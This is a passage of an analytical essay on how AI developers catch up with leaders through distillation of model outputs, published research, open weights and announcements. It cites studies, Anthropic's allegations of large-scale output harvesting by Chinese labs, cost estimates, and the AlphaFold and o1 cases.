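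However, the students did no better than before, and sometimes worse, on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming. Training on more ChatGPT text did not help. The students had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, which impressed raters who lacked the time or expertise to check the facts. One student explained a technical method in ChatGPT's format, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

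Narrow imitation worked much better. When the researchers trained a student on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling those in one test of factual knowledge, its accuracy on that test came close to ChatGPT's. They concluded that a follower could copy a specific behaviour fairly easily, but would need an enormous and varied set of outputs to copy everything. Starting from a larger base model improved the students far more than adding imitation data did.

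R1's students succeeded where these had failed. The amount of text cannot be the main reason, since 920 examples produced most of the improvement. R1's students started from stronger base models, and their training examples included the reasoning as well as the answer. A student trained only on finished answers has to infer how the teacher reached them, and the style of the answers may be the easiest thing to learn.

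But the newer results do not overturn the finding about broad imitation. DeepSeek tested its students on mathematics, science and programming, where traces should help most, and did not report whether they had gained the broad factual knowledge that the 2023 students failed to acquire.

Even when a student model is trained on reasoning traces, it may copy how the reasoning looks more closely than what the reasoning is for. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qı̄ng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens that R1, its six students and six comparison models used on reasoning problems, and compared the counts with how long people spent on the same problems.

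R1 tended to write more on problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.34 for the students and 0.53 for the comparison models. Relative to their accuracy, the students wrote about 2.4 times as much as the comparison models, regardless of how hard the problem was. This extra length raises what a follower pays for each answer it serves.

The students were nevertheless more accurate, averaging 90.0% across the six tasks, against 85.7% for the comparison models and 97.2% for R1. Most of the gain came from formal problems such as syllogisms, where accuracy rose from 83.9% to 96.4%. On questions about everyday situations, which depend more on general understanding than on step-by-step logic, the average rose only from 64.8% to 67.1%.

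The study treats the comparison models as the students before distillation, but this is accurate for only one of the six. According to DeepSeek's paper, the other five students started from base models, whereas the comparison models had also been trained to follow instructions. The results therefore show that the students allocate effort poorly, but not that distillation removed a skill they had before.

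### When the teacher is far ahead of the student

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) is among the papers that report a capacity gap, in which a small model learns less from a very capable teacher than from one closer to its own level. The student may lack the capacity to follow the teacher's long or complicated reasoning. If the capacity gap were general, followers would gain less from copying as leaders pulled further ahead.

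Kajitsuka and colleagues accept that the capacity gap exists but question how much it matters in practice. They repeated Li and colleagues' experiments with the original data and code, and also compared each student's performance before and after distillation, which the original study had not done. On five mathematics tests, most of the students had got worse, so the earlier experiments had been comparing how much distillation had harmed each student. Li and colleagues had also used only problems that both teachers solved, which removed the stronger teacher's advantage of supplying solutions to harder problems.

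The researchers then designed a test closer to real use. They chose 15 varied reasoning tasks on which the teachers were well ahead of the students, and trained students on every problem their teacher could solve. In one set of comparisons, the teachers were Qwen models of 14 and 72 billion weights. Distillation reliably helped on 11 of the tasks, and on eight of those the smallest students still did better with the weaker teacher. In another set, one teacher wrote short reasoning and the other long. Here distillation reliably helped on ten tasks, and a capacity gap appeared on only two. Where the teachers' own scores were far apart, the stronger teacher produced students at least as good as the weaker teacher's.

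Eight tasks out of 11 is still a lot, so the capacity gap remains a concern for anyone making a very small model. It should matter less to a developer trying to match the leader, because the disadvantage of the stronger teacher shrank or reversed as the students grew, and such a developer will normally be training a large model.

Differences between the students and teachers may explain why distillation made models worse at mathematics in this study, when 920 examples from R1 had improved one so much. The students that got worse had already become good at mathematics through post-training, and most of their teachers were ordinary models with no special strength in reasoning. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overwrote some of what these students knew. Hu, Lu and colleagues used R1, one of the best reasoning models then available, to teach a base model that had not been through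 post-training. Copying seems to help most when the teacher has a skill that the student's developer has not yet been able to train.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student can beat its teacher on a particular test. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, students outscored a teacher of the same size and design, which solved 20.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. R1's 14B student beat R1 on a task about comparing people's qualities, by 97.7% to 94.2%, although with 84 problems the difference is about three questions. Such results are possible because a student is never an exact copy of its teacher. It keeps some of what it learned in its own pre-training, which may include things the teacher gets wrong.

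Imitation alone still can't make a student reliably better than its teacher without information from another source, because cross-entropy loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Perfect training would therefore reproduce the teacher's mistakes as well as its correct answers. R1 failed on about 15% of the 920 AIME problems, and a student that perfectly imitated its unfiltered answers would learn those failures too.

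The simplest way to improve on a teacher's average output is to check its answers. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems on an average attempt, but it solved 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. A follower can therefore ask each question many times and train its student only on the correct answers. It still gets no correct answers to train on for the remaining 10% of problems. Like RL, this method needs a reliable way to check answers, so it helps little with tasks such as writing a business plan. A trace that reaches the right answer may also contain faulty reasoning.

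Learning from several teachers can raise the limit on a student's performance further, because the teachers tend to make different mistakes. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models that differed only in their random starting points. A single model classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, and averaging the ten models' predictions raised this to 61.1%. One student trained on the averaged predictions reached 60.8%. A follower that buys outputs from several leading developers could benefit in a similar way, since one model may solve problems that another can't. The follower would still be limited to problems that at least one of the models can solve.

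RL can remove the ceiling, because the reward comes from checking the student's own attempts and does not depend on a teacher's ability. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL alone, without examples of reasoning to imitate, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. RL can also improve a model already fine-tuned on examples. An early version of R1, fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, solved 23.2% of the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, and this rose to 30.4% after the first round of RL. DeepSeek expected RL to substantially improve its distilled students too, but left that experiment to others.

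Distillation and RL work well together. In RL, a model that never solves a problem earns no reward, so it has nothing to learn from. DeepSeek's early attempts to apply RL directly to models with 7 and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. Distilling first can let a student solve enough problems for RL to improve it further.

The RL runs for R1 and R1-Zero used about 28 times as much computing power as creating the training examples did. A follower can skip most of that computation while it is catching up with a teacher. To get past the teacher, it has to run RL itself and find or build the problems and the software that checks the answers, so it gives up much of what it saved by copying.

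## What distillation has done for followers in practice

Most of the successful experiments described so far used R1 as the teacher, whose weights DeepSeek published for anyone to use. But a follower trying to catch up with the leader usually wants the abilities of a closed model. Most public evidence about distilling closed models comes from the companies that sell them, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has released the most detailed figures.

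### The scale that Anthropic alleges

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using Claude's outputs to train their own models without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's reply. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The developers mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and agentic work, in which a model plans and carries out a task over many steps. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as rewards for RL. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. A follower can evidently start collecting a new model's outputs within a day of its release, although training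 on them takes much longer.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger counts. The last column of the table shows each count divided by the length of the period it covers.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
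| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's count is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. According to Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, Anthropic had also told two American senators in June that Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

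Anthropic says the developers wanted Claude's reasoning traces and its ability in long programming and agentic tasks, and that Alibaba used the material in three versions of its Qwen models. But many of the exchanges had other purposes. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own, saving some of the exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with its research software and RL training environments. The counts therefore measure how heavily these developers used Claude, which is only loosely related to how much their models learned from it.

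The counts also come from a single company that is asking governments to act against the developers it names. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Washington think tank SCSP, treats Anthropic's earlier counts as allegations that lack independent verification.

Other American companies have made similar accusations with fewer details. When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of taking reasoning traces that OpenAI did not normally show to customers. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, describes this accusation in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* OpenAI raised the subject again in a 2026 letter to Congress. Google has also described such activity but did not explicitly name the developers responsible, according to CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank.

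On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese developers of systematically mining American models since 2024. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies' statement supports the companies' accusations, but the two are not fully independent because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

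When Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who thought Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". China's Commerce Ministry replied to the American agencies in September. It called the charges groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Describing distillation as neutral and widely used defends the practice, but does little to settle how much of it took place.

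Chinese organisations' own documents are better evidence that they train on the outputs of American models. In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 Chinese and English examples for training a large Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material before training smaller Qwen models on it.

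These documents are independent of the accusers' claims, and Reuters concludes from them that the practice has spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. But they cannot confirm Anthropic's counts. The examples are small compared with the millions of exchanges that Anthropic alleges, and most involve improving a modest model at a particular task.

### What the outputs would cost

Even very large amounts of a leader's text cost little compared with frontier development. The table assumes a price of $20 per million output tokens, twice the hypothetical price used earlier for R1's training examples.

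| Text | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The set that DeepSeek used to train R1's students | 4 billion | $80,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of what MiniMax collected from Claude | 100 billion | $2 million |
| Alibaba's 151 million exchanges | 1.5 trillion | $30 million |

The last two rows assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, the low end of Lambert's range of 10,000 to 25,000. Epoch AI multiplied the same figure by 10 million exchanges to get 100 billion tokens. The table also assumes that the follower pays full price for the answers, keeps all of them and pays nothing for the text it sends. The last assumption understates the follower's cost, because a request in a long programming task can include a lot of code.

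Higher assumptions raise the cost but don't make it large. At 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba would have paid about $75 million. The cost would be about the same at 10,000 tokens per exchange and $50 per million tokens, the price Exame gives for Fable, a more capable Anthropic model. At 25,000 tokens and the $50 price, it would be about $190 million, although Anthropic says Alibaba used its Opus models.

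The $30 million is 0.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Kyle Chan's 2026 testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. In an average year of that plan, $30 million would be less than 0.2% of the company's AI investment, and even $190 million would be only about 1%.

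The $30 million buys only text, so its ratio to the $5 billion, 0.006, is not an imitation cost ratio. The follower still has to work out how to use the text, which Lambert calls "fundamentally a research problem" because training on a particular teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse for no obvious reason. He adds in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding good questions to ask is often the hardest part. A developer with more research experience should therefore get more out of the same text, as the idea of absorptive capacity predicts.

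Open datasets give some idea of how much text a developer can use. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists three well-known fine-tuning sets, with about 10 million tokens in 2023, 500 million in 2024 and 10 billion in 2025. Olmo 3 used 20 billion. Lambert thought a set ten times that size would be reasonable, so he accepted that the amounts MiniMax and Moonshot had allegedly collected by February could meaningfully improve their post-training. Alibaba's 1.5 trillion tokens would be 75 times Olmo 3's set. Either Alibaba used the text for much more than ordinary fine-tuning, or a large part of it never became training data.

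Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. That judgement made sense in February, but according to the September report, DeepSeek was responsible for 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks.

### What followers gained

Measuring what distillation did for a follower would require comparing its models with those it would have built without a teacher. Nobody has made this comparison for a developer near the frontier. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in programming, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its report doesn't quantify them. Outside estimates rely on smaller models or on expert judgement.

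Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can let a developer reach broad, near-frontier ability with several times less compute. Without a teacher, matching the scores of models distilled from R1 would have taken several times more pre-training compute on a science test and at least hundreds of times more on a mathematics test. Because these estimates differed so much, Epoch AI looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

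None of these examples directly measures how much compute a rival would save. Training on fewer tokens and running a smaller model are different kinds of saving. OpenAI can also train its mini models on the full probabilities of its larger ones, which a rival cannot get. Even so, the mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces a tenfold compute shortage severalfold without closing it, and that savings are much larger for a developer interested only in particular skills.

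An October 2026 article in the Hindustan Times puts Chinese developers about three to six months behind the best American models. It cites an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that without distillation that gap could almost double. The article does not explain how he arrived at the estimate.

A simple model shows that the two estimates are compatible. Suppose that a model's ability depends only on effective compute, that the leader has k times as much as the follower, and that both amounts grow by a factor of g each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

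lag = log k / log g

years. If distillation makes the follower's compute go s times as far, the lag becomes

lag = log (k / s) / log g

With a tenfold shortage (k = 10) and a threefold saving (s = 3), the lag with distillation is 52% of the lag without it, whatever the growth rate. Losing distillation would therefore make the lag 1.9 times as long, which fits Khan's "almost double". The result depends heavily on the saving, as the lag would become 1.4 times as long if s were 2 and 3.3 times as long if s were 5. Epoch AI's "several-fold" covers most of that range, so the agreement does not strongly support either estimate.

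The growth of RL has led people to opposite conclusions about distillation. The Hindustan Times article reports that American developers now use more than half of their computing resources for RL and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that trains on the outputs of their models gets some of the results very cheaply, so one view is that followers have more to copy as the leaders do more RL.

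Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important for the same reason. He expects it to help most at the start of post-training, when a developer moves into a new field where the leaders are well ahead, such as advanced physics problems. Training on a first set of a leader's answers gives the student model some ability there. The developer then has to generate and filter more data and run extensive RL. Most of the computing in RL goes into producing the student's own attempts, and the leader's answers cannot replace them. As RL contributes more to the finished model, those answers contribute a smaller share.

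The disagreement depends on how much RL the teacher's text can replace. It clearly replaced a lot for DeepSeek's 32B student, whose teacher was far ahead of it. A developer close to the frontier learns less from each answer and has to do more of the remaining work itself.

Followers also have substitutes for a closed teacher. They can start RL without one, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, or learn from open-weight models. Lambert reports that builders of open training sets often get the best results from a smaller, unexpected teacher instead of the strongest one. Followers can also pay experts to write out solutions, as American developers do through specialised data companies. But after visiting most of China's leading developers, Xu (2026) reports in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* that the country has no comparable data industry. One team told him it had tried local suppliers and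 found their work poor.

Xu therefore sees distillation mainly as a quick fix for a shortage of data. He expects losing it would be a temporary setback, because data companies are much easier to create than advanced chip factories. If he is right, Khan's estimate could be accurate for the first months after a cut-off but too high a few years later.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that Chinese developers are distilling American models and that this helps them, but she thinks it is unlikely to be the only reason, or even the main one, that they follow so closely. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) explains that distillation can speed up or replace parts of a developer's training process but cannot reproduce a whole model.

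Kyle Chan similarly told the House committee that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. He pointed to original work such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the computation and memory models need, which Z.ai and others have adopted. He also listed smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad among the likely reasons Chinese developers have stayed close.

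Both testified in April 2026, before Anthropic published its much larger counts. People with access to private information still disagreed later in the year. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several, including engineering, algorithms and model design. Anthropic said in February that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. All of these sources have reasons to favour the answers they give.

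It may not be possible to divide the gain among the factors. Results from models trained on ChatGPT's and R1's outputs suggest that outputs help a developer more when its base model is strong, so part of the gain comes from combining the two.

### What resemblance and a steady lag can prove

Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Analysts also draw family trees of models by comparing the words and phrases each one overuses. Epoch AI notes that one such comparison seems to show DeepSeek switching from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini.

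Lambert attributes the resemblance to fine-tuning, because a model that learns to predict a teacher's text also learns its frequent word patterns, including the teacher's name. Resemblance is therefore decent evidence that a teacher's text was in the training data, but weak evidence of how it got there. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines, an American developer, began fine-tuning its model Inkling with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Kimi had picked up habits from Claude, Inkling could have acquired them without its developer using Claude. CNAS expects abilities to spread in the same way, with one Chinese developer distilling an American model and others then learning from that developer's model.

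Resemblance to the teacher is an even poorer guide to how much ability a student model gained. Models trained on ChatGPT's outputs picked up its style but not its knowledge, while a model trained on R1's outputs kept most of its new ability even without R1's characteristic words.

The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, bases a different argument on timing. Its *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* observes that since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. The institute thinks a repeated cycle of distillation and release explains this better than independent innovation does. Distillation would produce a steady lag if each new American model gave followers fresh text and they always took about the same time to use it.

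But a steady lag can also occur without any copying. In the model above, if s is 1, distillation saves nothing, and the follower still stays log k / log g years behind as long as the shortage and the growth rate stay constant. Epoch AI favours this explanation, guessing that the overall compute gap has been fairly stable. Followers that learned from papers, or just from the news that something was possible, could also arrive a few months late each time. Lambert adds that Chinese developers pay more attention to standard tests, which makes them look somewhat closer than they are.

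The history of the gap does not identify a cause either. In SCSP's six snapshots of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which end in November 2025, the American lead was smallest in January 2025 and had roughly tripled by November. The low point came more than a year before Anthropic published its first counts, but this does not rule out distillation as a cause, because Chinese developers may have been distilling on a large scale before anyone published counts, as OpenAI and the American agencies allege. SCSP says that such convergence "does not establish causation".

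### ByteDance's decision not to distil

Comparing developers that distil with one that does not would be more informative, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, may make that possible. According to the Hindustan Times article, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. The Chinese technology site LatePost paraphrased him as reasoning that distillation could help ByteDance keep closing the gap with the frontier but would make it difficult to get ahead. He also acknowledged that avoiding it was making the company fall behind.

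His admission is evidence that distillation helps, because executives rarely volunteer that their own policy is making their products worse, but it doesn't show how much distillation helps. Suppose ByteDance was level with Alibaba in July 2026 and three months behind a year later. Distillation would be worth about three months to Alibaba only if nothing else had changed between the two companies.

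Some of ByteDance's advantages would make distillation look less valuable than it is. ByteDance has other large sources of income, so it can afford to offer weaker models for a while. Xu also considers the data from its video services at least as good as Google's. A smaller developer without these advantages would probably suffer more from giving up distillation.

Xu went further and suggested that the AI divisions of large Chinese technology companies have much less need to distil than independent developers do. He noted in mid-June that Anthropic had publicly accused only independents. Within three months, Anthropic had attributed by far its largest count to Alibaba and a smaller one to Xiaomi. Alibaba may still depend on distillation less than Moonshot does, but it evidently found some use for Claude's outputs despite having plenty of its own data.

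Other differences would exaggerate distillation's value. ByteDance has to build new sources of training data, and its models may get worse during the change even if they later recover. The company may also have been falling behind for unrelated reasons, in which case refusing to copy on principle would be a flattering explanation to give employees. The decision may not have removed distillation completely, because ByteDance's models may still have learned from other developers' outputs indirectly, through text on the web.

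Anthropic tightened its defences after August and says it has cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it doubts the effect will last. If that figure is right, ByteDance's competitors were also training on much less new text from Claude within a few months of Zhang's announcement, so comparing them with ByteDance would understate how much distillation had helped.

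## Published research, released models and proof that something works

Followers also learn from what other developers choose to make public, including research papers, open-weight models and announcements of new results. Most of this is free and lawful, so a leader cannot cut it off by closing customers' accounts.

### What each kind of information saves

A follower that has a description of a method can skip part of the search for it, and a more detailed description lets it skip more. A paper with code, settings and an account of what failed can make most trial runs unnecessary, while a short talk may only narrow the options.

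With an open-weight model, a follower also avoids the training run and can use the model immediately, fine-tune it, or use it as a teacher for another model. But Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* points out that the weights don't reveal the full training data, what the developer filtered out, or how it intervened during training. A follower can therefore use the model without learning how to build a better one.

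Merely learning that something is possible makes success more likely, though it doesn't make any experiment cheaper. Suppose a research programme costs $10 million and its managers give it a one-in-five chance of working. On average, they would spend $50 million per success. If a rival's announcement raises the chance to one in two, the average falls to $20 million. Managers who value success at $30 million would therefore approve the programme only after the announcement.

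An announcement that something works nearly always comes with some description of the method, so it is hard to tell how much the news alone helped other developers.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. By 2020, biologists had been trying for 50 years to predict the shape from the chain. Every two years, a competition called CASP tests prediction programs on structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next-best entry.

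DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) announced the result on November 30. The company gave a brief talk the next day and promised a paper and software, but said little else. In a feature republished by Portside, the computational chemist Minkyung Baek recalled, "I felt like I lost my job at the time." She worked in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had come second in the competition.

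The talk had given other researchers an outline. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas that DeepMind disclosed:

- The network started from the aligned sequences of related proteins, instead of statistics that other software had computed from them.
- It used attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of the chain to one another.
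- Two connected tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distances between amino acids, repeatedly exchanged information.
- A later stage adjusted the positions of the atoms directly.
- DeepMind trained the whole system together, from the input sequence to the final positions.

According to Epoch AI, the talk left out the specific architecture, the loss functions and the training innovations. Baek and colleagues therefore tried many ways of passing information between the parts of a network. A two-track version did considerably better than their own competition entry. They then added a third track for positions in space, so that all three kinds of information could influence one another throughout.

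They released a preprint on this system, RoseTTAFold, in June 2021. The journal version appeared on July 15, the same day as DeepMind's full paper. "Our work is really based on their advances," Baker said, according to GeekWire.

| | AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold |
|---|---|---|
| Average TM-score on the CASP14 proteins | 90.2 | 80.3 |
| Training hardware | 128 TPU v3 cores for about 11 days | 64 V100 chips for four weeks |
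| Epoch AI's estimate of training compute (operations) | 3 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

The TM-score measures how well the predicted shape matches the true one, and a perfect match scores 100. Epoch AI read both scores off a chart, so they are approximate.

The estimate of RoseTTAFold's compute is less certain than the scores. It implies a peak speed of about 30 trillion operations per second for each chip, but a V100 can reach about four times that speed when software uses its specialised matrix circuits. If the team's software used them, RoseTTAFold may have needed more compute than AlphaFold 2. Neither compute figure includes the experiments before the final training run, so the imitation cost ratio is unknown.

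The time the two teams took is a better guide. DeepMind had entered a completely different system in the previous round, two years earlier. If the redesign took most of those two years, Baek and colleagues spent roughly a third as long on their version. That is much less than the 70% Mansfield found for manufactured products, but RoseTTAFold was also less accurate than DeepMind's system. Baek and colleagues suggest this may be partly because their hardware limited the size of the models they could try.

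The team could use such a brief outline because it had already built up expertise over years of work on the problem. Anyone who waited until July 15 could read the whole method and run DeepMind's own code.

### OpenAI's o1 and the models that followed it

OpenAI announced o1, the first of the reasoning models described earlier, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company had used large-scale RL to train the model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Results kept improving with more RL compute and with more time spent on each answer. The company also published test scores and several sample traces.

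OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), did not describe the RL algorithm or the training problems. OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning traces from customers, giving "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. Three weeks later, it posted a talk with the same title, in which three of o1's developers described in general terms how the model broke problems into steps and corrected its errors.

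On November 20, less than ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek (2024) released a preview of R1. DeepSeek claimed that it matched o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI had put on sale, on two mathematics tests. But o1-preview solved only 44.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, against 74.4% for the full o1. DeepSeek released R1 itself in January 2025 with a score of 79.8%, passing the best single-attempt score that OpenAI had published about four months earlier.

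DeepSeek was much more open than OpenAI had been. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* describes a free licence for R1's code and weights that let anyone train new models on R1's outputs. DeepSeek's paper explained how R1 was trained and described some approaches that had failed. Later developers could therefore skip much of DeepSeek's trial and error, and the models distilled from R1 showed that some developers could also skip reinforcement learning.

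Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and speculatively guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. The guess assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added relatively little compute in post-training, so the tenfold difference mostly reflects the compute used to train the two base models. It does not mean that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's discovery with a tenth of the compute.

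### Why release dates understate the lag

The ten weeks and the four months measure the time between releases, but the leader may have had its model working long before anyone outside knew about it. The follower may also have held its model back for a while. The true lag is

lag = time between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay runs from the day a developer's model reached the capability to the day it was released. Suppose OpenAI held o1 for 20 weeks and DeepSeek held its preview for two. The ten weeks between releases would then conceal a lag of 28 weeks. The 20 and the two are invented, but OpenAI certainly had o1 before September 12, because it had already trained a further model from o1 and entered it in an international programming contest.

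The dates are clearer for AlphaFold 2, which made its competition predictions between May and July 2020, at least four months before DeepMind announced the result. RoseTTAFold was therefore about a year behind, although its preprint appeared only six or seven months after the announcement.

Release dates can make a follower look slower at copying than it was. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, but Anthropic did not release one until February 2025. If the story is true, the gap between releases mainly reflects when Anthropic chose to sell a reasoning model.

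### Whether the news helped or rivals were already close

In 1954, Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and several other runners did it within the next two years. Epoch AI compares those later runners to AI developers that see a rival's breakthrough, realise they can do the same and try much harder. But the later runners had also been training for years, and some might soon have succeeded without his example.

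The same doubt applies to o1. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes o1 as an extension of asking a model to "think step by step", a trick known from a May 2022 paper. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* notes that Anthropic's models already wrote some thoughts that users could not see. DeepSeek had developed GRPO, the RL algorithm it later used for R1, before OpenAI announced o1. Ten weeks is also very little time to build a reasoning model from nothing.

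OpenAI's announcement could still have helped developers who were already working on reasoning. They learned from it that large-scale RL kept producing gains, so a team with several possible approaches could move its people and chips to RL. DeepSeek could have been close to a similar result before the September announcement and have moved faster afterwards.

AlphaFold 2 is stronger evidence that an announcement can help. Research groups had worked on protein structure prediction for decades, yet the next-best entry in the 2020 competition had a median error nearly three times as large as AlphaFold 2's. A university team then closed much of the gap in about half a year and credited DeepMind's advances. However, the team had an outline of the method, so its progress shows how much a partial description can help rather than the effect of the news alone.

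If rivals were already working on the same ideas, each did much of the discovery work itself. The lag would then be short even though the imitation cost ratio was high, and the leader could not have prevented this by keeping secrets. If the news that something works is itself useful to rivals, a leader helps them whenever it sells a new kind of product, even if it publishes nothing about how the product works. It could avoid this only by using the capability internally and keeping it secret.

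### Who still publishes

Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017. In 2025, a DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The newspaper, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), also reported that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish.

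According to Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or weaknesses in Google's products became particularly hard to publish. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

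A six-month embargo on a paper is a long delay for a rival that is only three to six months behind. By the time the paper appears, the rival may have found the method on its own or moved on to something else. The embargo would harm a university group less, because it is not racing to release a product.

The report on DeepMind relied on seven current and former scientists and did not count the papers that the rules had delayed or stopped. A count of all published papers could also be misleading, since a company can publish more papers every year while keeping its most useful methods secret. The evidence for a decline in openness therefore consists mostly of policies and individual decisions, such as OpenAI's choice to hide o1's traces.

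Greater secrecy among leaders should slow smaller developers down. The main model in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms and data, but the paper acknowledges that progress at smaller developers could slow substantially if leaders kept their improvements private.

Some followers have moved toward open models and others toward closed ones. Epoch AI reports that several Chinese developers released open-weight models after DeepSeek published R1. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, named DeepSeek as a reason for opening its ERNIE 4.5. Alibaba has published most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, and by April 2026 it seemed to be moving further toward closed models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in July 2024 calling open source "the path forward", but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned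 to keep its next models closed at first and offer open versions "eventually".

Openness can help a developer win users and attention while its models are behind, but the developer has less reason to stay open as it catches up. Governments can also limit openness. Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including some not yet released, although they had announced no final policy.

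### Building on another developer's weights

Many developers now begin with a Chinese open-weight model. Sequoia Capital cites figures showing that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1% of new fine-tuned and adapted open models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. A developer that starts from Qwen avoids the cost of pre-training and can also study the network's design.

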